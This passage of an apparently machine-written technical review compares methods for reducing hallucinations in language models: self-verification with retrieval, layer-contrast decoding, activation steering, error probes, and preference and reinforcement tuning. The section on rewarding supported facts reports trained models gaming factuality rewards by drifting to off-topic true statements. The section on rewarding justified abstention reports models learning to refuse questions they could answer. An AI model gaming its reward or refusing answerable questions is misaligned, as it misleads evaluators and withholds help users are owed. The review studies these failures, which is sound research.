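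Outside evidence can make a large difference when it contains the right fact, as the database did in Polat and colleagues' chemistry test. That test is close to the best case, because a database returns one clean value, while the pages from a web search may disagree.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Ashly Joseph of Cisco, combines self-checking with retrieval in CoVe-RAG+, a system for engineers. The model drafts its answer from retrieved documents, writes a question about each claim and answers it from the same documents. If the system has low confidence in an answer, it searches again and repeats the question. It flags any claim it still can't verify for the user to judge.

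Joseph tested the system on engineering questions with fine-tuned Mistral and Llama models, and reports a FActScore of 55.9 for CoVe alone, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for the combination. However, Dhuliawala and colleagues had earlier reported the same three scores for biographies written by Llama 65B. In their paper, 55.9 is the score of the draft *without* CoVe, 60.8 is the score of joint CoVe and 71.4 is the score of factor+revise. All six of Joseph's precision and recall figures also appear in their tables, though two-digit decimals could match by chance. Joseph doesn't explain the match, so these scores can't establish that the combination works.

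Five mechanical engineers also rated a sample of 100 answers for factual accuracy, giving an average of 3.8 out of 5 to CoVe alone and 4.6 to CoVe with retrieval. The published ratings don't include retrieval alone, so we can't tell whether adding CoVe to retrieval improved accuracy. Joseph acknowledges that the system still needs full testing in fields such as medicine and law.

### When the documents are wrong or irrelevant

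A check against documents can correct a claim only if the collection contains the right information and the search finds it. Joseph traced 8% of CoVe-RAG+'s mistakes to outdated standards documents. *SoK* also warns that a system that must give citations may attach irrelevant passages to its claims.

Models also tend to accept false passages. Huang describes experiments in which researchers wrote a coherent false account and gave it to models as their only outside source, and the models readily accepted it. Agreement between passages is weak protection, since several web pages may derive from one article.

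One remedy is to label each passage with its source so that the model can weigh the passages accordingly, though it still has to determine which sources are reliable. In a test of a system called Astute RAG, these labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another, with an overall gain of 0.6.

Huang suggests a way to find which part of such a system failed. Researchers can give the model a verified passage directly, replace it with a plausible false one, or move it elsewhere in the prompt. If the model answers correctly with the verified passage, the search failed. If the answer changes when the passage moves, the model has trouble using evidence in a long prompt.

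### DoLa: comparing late and early layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a program normally reads its prediction for the next token from the last one. With open weights, the program can also read a prediction from an earlier layer. DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) favours tokens whose probability grows between the two, on the theory that factual knowledge has more influence in the later layers. Each candidate token w gets the score

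score(w) = log p_last(w) − log p_early(w)

and the program considers only tokens that the last layer already finds plausible. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is", with these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Earlier layer | Last layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Canberra | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| Vienna | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 4.61 |

Greedy decoding picks Sydney, while DoLa, which favors tokens whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the final one, picks Canberra. Canberra's probability grew sixfold. Vienna's grew a hundredfold, so it would win if DoLa didn't first exclude tokens that the final layer rates as implausible.

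DoLa's main weakness is that a token's probability can grow for reasons unrelated to truth. Huang notes that the growth may reflect an increasingly confident mistake, as we might expect with a popular myth that the model has learned well. DoLa also can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

Context-aware decoding uses a similar formula to make a model rely more on a document. It compares the model's predictions with and without the document and favours the tokens that the document makes more likely. If the document gives a wrong date, the method can favour that date, making the answer more faithful to the document but less factual.

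### Inference-time intervention: shifting the activations

Inference-time intervention changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its parts as it generates text. Researchers first run the model on true and false statements. They then train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the output of each attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier tokens). They keep the heads whose probes best separate true statements from false ones, and for each they calculate a direction v that leads from false to true. As the model writes, a program shifts the output h of each chosen head:

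h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the shift. Adding a vector takes very little computation, so an answer costs hardly more than usual.

The method assumes that a direction which indicates whether a statement is true will also influence what the model writes. Huang points out that these are separate claims. Moving a thermometer's needle doesn't heat the room, even though the needle's position indicates the temperature. Similarly, a probe's accuracy doesn't guarantee that the shift will reduce false statements.

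Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, tested DoLa and inference-time intervention on Llama models, using biographies and answers to medical questions. They counted correct and incorrect statements separately. Neither method produced both more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones. The methods either increased both counts or reduced both.

### Predicting an error before the model writes it

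A probe can also serve as a warning. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, read a model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it has written any of its answer. They train probes on the attention heads in every layer, keep the best head in each and average the layers' scores:

warning score = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ) / m

L₁ to Lₘ are the scores from the m layers, and a higher average means an error is more likely. Guo and colleagues compared this average with a formula that learns a weight for each layer. Learned weights raised AUROC, the measure of how well a detector ranks errors above correct answers, by at most 0.72 points. The layers largely repeat the same information, and estimating many weights from few examples introduces error.

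The method had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 combinations of six open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and four benchmarks. However, the prompts in three of the benchmarks contain a finished statement and a question about whether it is true. Only TruthfulQA tests whether the probe can predict errors in an answer the model has not yet written.

This probe runs before the model answers, so it can't rely on the answer's wording, such as the denials that open many true answers in TruthfulQA. It could still learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Guo and colleagues' main comparison doesn't rule this out, because they trained and tested the probe on different questions from the same benchmark.

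### Whether these signals carry over

A warning signal is much more useful if it works on subjects and languages it wasn't trained on. Alansari and colleagues' detectors did worse when transferred between English and Arabic, but they still worked for most of the six models. They transferred better for the multilingual models Phi-4-mini and Aya than for Allam and Silma, which specialise in Arabic.

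The transfer also depended on rescaling the signals from each language separately, because token probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic than in English. Doing the same for a new language would require a batch of the model's answers in that language, but no labels for them.

Transfer between subjects was less predictable. Within Arabic, it varied with the datasets the researchers used for training and testing. For some models, the signal was weak even without transfer. Detectors trained and tested on HalluScore, the Arabic benchmark, reached an AUROC of 80% for Aya but only 57% for Phi-4-mini, where guessing gives 50%.

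In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined whether signals carry over from one model to another. They scored each attention head by how well a probe on it could tell whether an answer agreed with a supplied text or image. Scores correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98 between models built on the same base model. When they used a different dataset for each model, the correlations were 0.51 to 0.64 within the Vicuna family, but only 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral 7B. A developer can therefore probably reuse an open model's head scores after fine-tuning it, but not after switching to another family.

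Choi and colleagues then strengthen the high-scoring heads and report that this makes language models better at picking out factual answers on HaluEval. They calculated the scores from 292 examples in HaluEval's question-answering set, where false answers are usually much longer than true ones, so a head could score well by tracking length. The scores also concern faithfulness to a source, so they are weak evidence of how a head handles facts that the model has to recall.

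### Preference tuning on factual scores

Training changes the weights themselves, so the model should need no correction afterwards. Tian and colleagues used Min and colleagues' FActScore to generate the training data without human labels:

1. The model writes ten short biographies of each person.
2. FActScore rates every biography against Wikipedia.
3. A program forms all 45 possible pairs of biographies and marks the one with the higher score as better, leaving out ties.
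4. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

With 296 people in the training set, this gives up to 13,320 pairs. For each pair, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better)/π₀(better)) − log(π(worse)/π₀(worse))])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to a text, π₀ is the probability the model gave it before training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better text gains probability relative to the worse one. The number β controls how far the model can move from its starting point.

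The tuned 7-billion-parameter model had an error rate 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions, when tested on people and medical conditions that were not in its training examples. The tuning was the only method compared that both increased the number of correct statements and reduced the number of incorrect ones.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs no documents. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama 7B answered it 20 times, and the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers became the claim's score. This resembles CoVe's factored checking but happens during training instead of every time someone asks a question. The resulting model came close to improving both counts but did not. Wikipedia therefore provided a somewhat better training signal than the model's own consistency, as we would expect if a model sometimes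 repeats the same mistake.

Because FActScore was used both to choose the training pairs and to grade the results, the model may have learned the evaluator's quirks as well as how to be accurate. *Mask-DPO* (2025), which applies a finer-grained form of preference tuning to Llama 3.1 8B, addresses this weakness by training with one evaluator and testing with both that evaluator and FActScore.

### Rewarding supported facts

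Preference tuning usually trains the model on a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The most common algorithm in the recent work, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

Developers have mostly used this kind of training for mathematics and programming, and it may have made long factual answers less accurate. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two open reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of prompts, using VeriScore, which checks claims with Google Search. Factual precision was 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% for QwQ-32B, against 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ gave more supported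 facts than its counterpart and R1 gave fewer, so longer answers can't explain both declines. The paired models may differ in more than their reasoning training, but this comparison is better evidence than the short-question tests.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for factual answers:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first term is close to factual precision. The second term rewards detail. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over the original model's and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ weight the last two terms.

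#### Saying less and drifting off the question

A model can get perfect precision by stating a single true fact. Adding 1 to T discourages this, because one correct fact then scores 1/2 while 50 correct facts score 50/51. The problem appeared when Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used simple fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the most precise of ten answers. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported facts fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

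Rewarding detail as well as precision created a different problem. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early run, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on both precision and detail, even though these facts were not about Wildes.

The table shows the results for different combinations of the three terms. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so a figure below 50% means the answers got worse overall.

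| Reward | Precision | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

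The run with the best precision would have ranked first on both FActScore and VeriScore, but it produced the least helpful answers. Its answers contained more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the judge's preference as the relevance reward fixed most of this but lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with the precision-only run. A high weight on detail brought the problem back.

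Preference tuning with DPO had the same problem. Precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as in the best reinforcement learning run, but GPT-4o rated the new answers better only 37.8% of the time.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises answers with irrelevant or thin content.

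Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked their results. VeriScore treats claims that the search results don't settle as unsupported, so the training may also have taught the model to choose facts that are easy to find on Google.

#### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. An answer gets 1 if a verifier model finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues argue that a model has less to gain from changing its style when there is no partial credit.

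They trained Qwen3-8B this way and report a 39.3% reduction in its hallucination rate on long answers. The paper gives the starting rate as 76.2% in the introduction and 61.9% in the results. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by only 1.4%, compared with 22.8% when they used VeriScore as the reward. The description of the VeriScore run doesn't mention a relevance reward, and the comparison would be less impressive if there wasn't one.

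In principle, this reward also favours saying less. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims has about a 60% chance of containing no errors, and one with 20 has about a 36% chance. Chen, Asai and colleagues nevertheless found that the number of correct claims hardly changed while the number of false ones fell. It probably helped that the training penalised the model for moving far from its original behaviour, and that the researchers stopped training if the score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%.

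### Rewarding justified abstention

The same reward taught Qwen3-8B to say "I don't know", because an abstention contradicts nothing and so receives a reward of 1. Wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The model hadn't lost the knowledge, since its accuracy stayed about the same when the prompt told it to make its best guess. By contrast, *KARL* (2026) reports that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else eliminated abstentions, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring rules.

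Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, but when developers use it for training, a model may learn to refuse every question, including those it can answer, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0. Answering a question that the model gets right 90% of the time scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average, and answering one that it gets right 30% of the time scores 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8. With equal numbers of each, always answering scores −0.6 on average. The best policy is to answer only the easier questions, but refusing everything also improves the average, to 0.

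The model can get stuck there. If p is its probability of answering, the force that training exerts on its tendency to answer is proportional to

p(1 − p) × [value of answering − pull towards the original model]

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. As the model comes to refuse nearly every question, the reward for answering easy ones has less effect on training. Developers rely on a penalty for departing from the original model to prevent this kind of drift, but the penalty's effect shrinks too.

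In the experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped, within ten training steps, answering questions that it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually began to answer again. The mathematical proof covers a simplified model and, as Che and colleagues acknowledge, does not apply to ordinary language models, so the experiments matter more for practical use.

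GRPO can make things worse by removing the effect of the penalty's size. It divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's spread. If seven of eight sampled answers are wrong and one is an abstention, the abstention gets the same boost whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9. *KARL* identifies the same effect and reports that groups of this kind dominate what the model learns about abstaining.

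Several remedies are available:

- Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and states its confidence c, which earns 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stating its true chance of being right earns the most on average. Once training is over, a program withholds any answer whose confidence is too low. In their tests, this improved the share of questions answered, accuracy and calibration together.
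- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, first estimates how often the model gets each question right. It gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong, and reduces the reward if the model starts to abstain too much.
- *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps a fixed reward for abstention but tunes its size. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

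### How the alternatives compare with self-checking

The first row of the table uses the earlier example of a draft that leads to ten checking questions. The entries on true facts come from different experiments, so they show the direction of each method's effect but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Work for each answer | What the user or developer needs | Effect on true facts | Help with rare facts |
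|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe, factor+revise | 23 model calls | Only the model's text | Small loss | Can delete doubtful claims |
| CoVe with retrieval | The same calls and ten searches | A good collection of documents | Not established | Can supply missing facts |
| DoLa | One answer, with extra layer readings | Weights | Mixed | Limited to what the model knows |
| Inference-time intervention | One answer, with a small shift | Weights and labelled examples | Mixed | Limited to what the model knows |
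| Probe | One reading before the answer | Weights and labelled examples | None by itself | Can warn of an error |
| Preference tuning | One answer | Retraining and an automatic evaluator | Gain in the best case | Limited to what the model knows |
| Reinforcement learning | One answer, often with reasoning | Retraining on many processors | Gain with a relevance reward | Can teach abstention |

Training moves the extra computation from the user to the developer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used 40 high-end graphics processors to run the reinforcement learning and another 32 to check the claims. Their model then answers in one call, although it writes out its reasoning first. CoVe needs no training but repeats its checks for every question.

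None of the experiments here compares CoVe with decoding or training methods using the same model, questions and measure of truth. Banerjee and colleagues ran CoVe, DoLa and retrieval side by side, but measured only creativity. In separate studies of biographies, CoVe raised Llama 65B's FActScore by 15.5 points, and reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.1 8B's precision by 21.2 points, from 25.9% to 47.1%. The models, evaluators and starting scores all differ, so the larger gain doesn't show that training works better.

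The best direct evidence that retrieval helps more than self-checking on rare facts is still that PerplexityAI, which searches the web, was more accurate than CoVe about very obscure people. Even so, it was much less accurate about them than about famous people. Training with a few thousand prompts is also unlikely to teach a model many new facts. It mainly changes which already-learned facts appear in the model's answers and whether those answers acknowledge gaps.

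Developers can also combine these methods. Tian and colleagues found that preference tuning and factual decoding methods have complementary benefits. Developers could also use a probe to choose which answers to check more thoroughly. If it flagged one answer in five, and only those went through factor+revise, the average number of calls per answer would fall from 23 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 23 = 5.4. However, any errors the probe missed would go unchecked, and Guo and colleagues tested their probe on single statements and answers to short questions, not on the long texts where CoVe has helped most.
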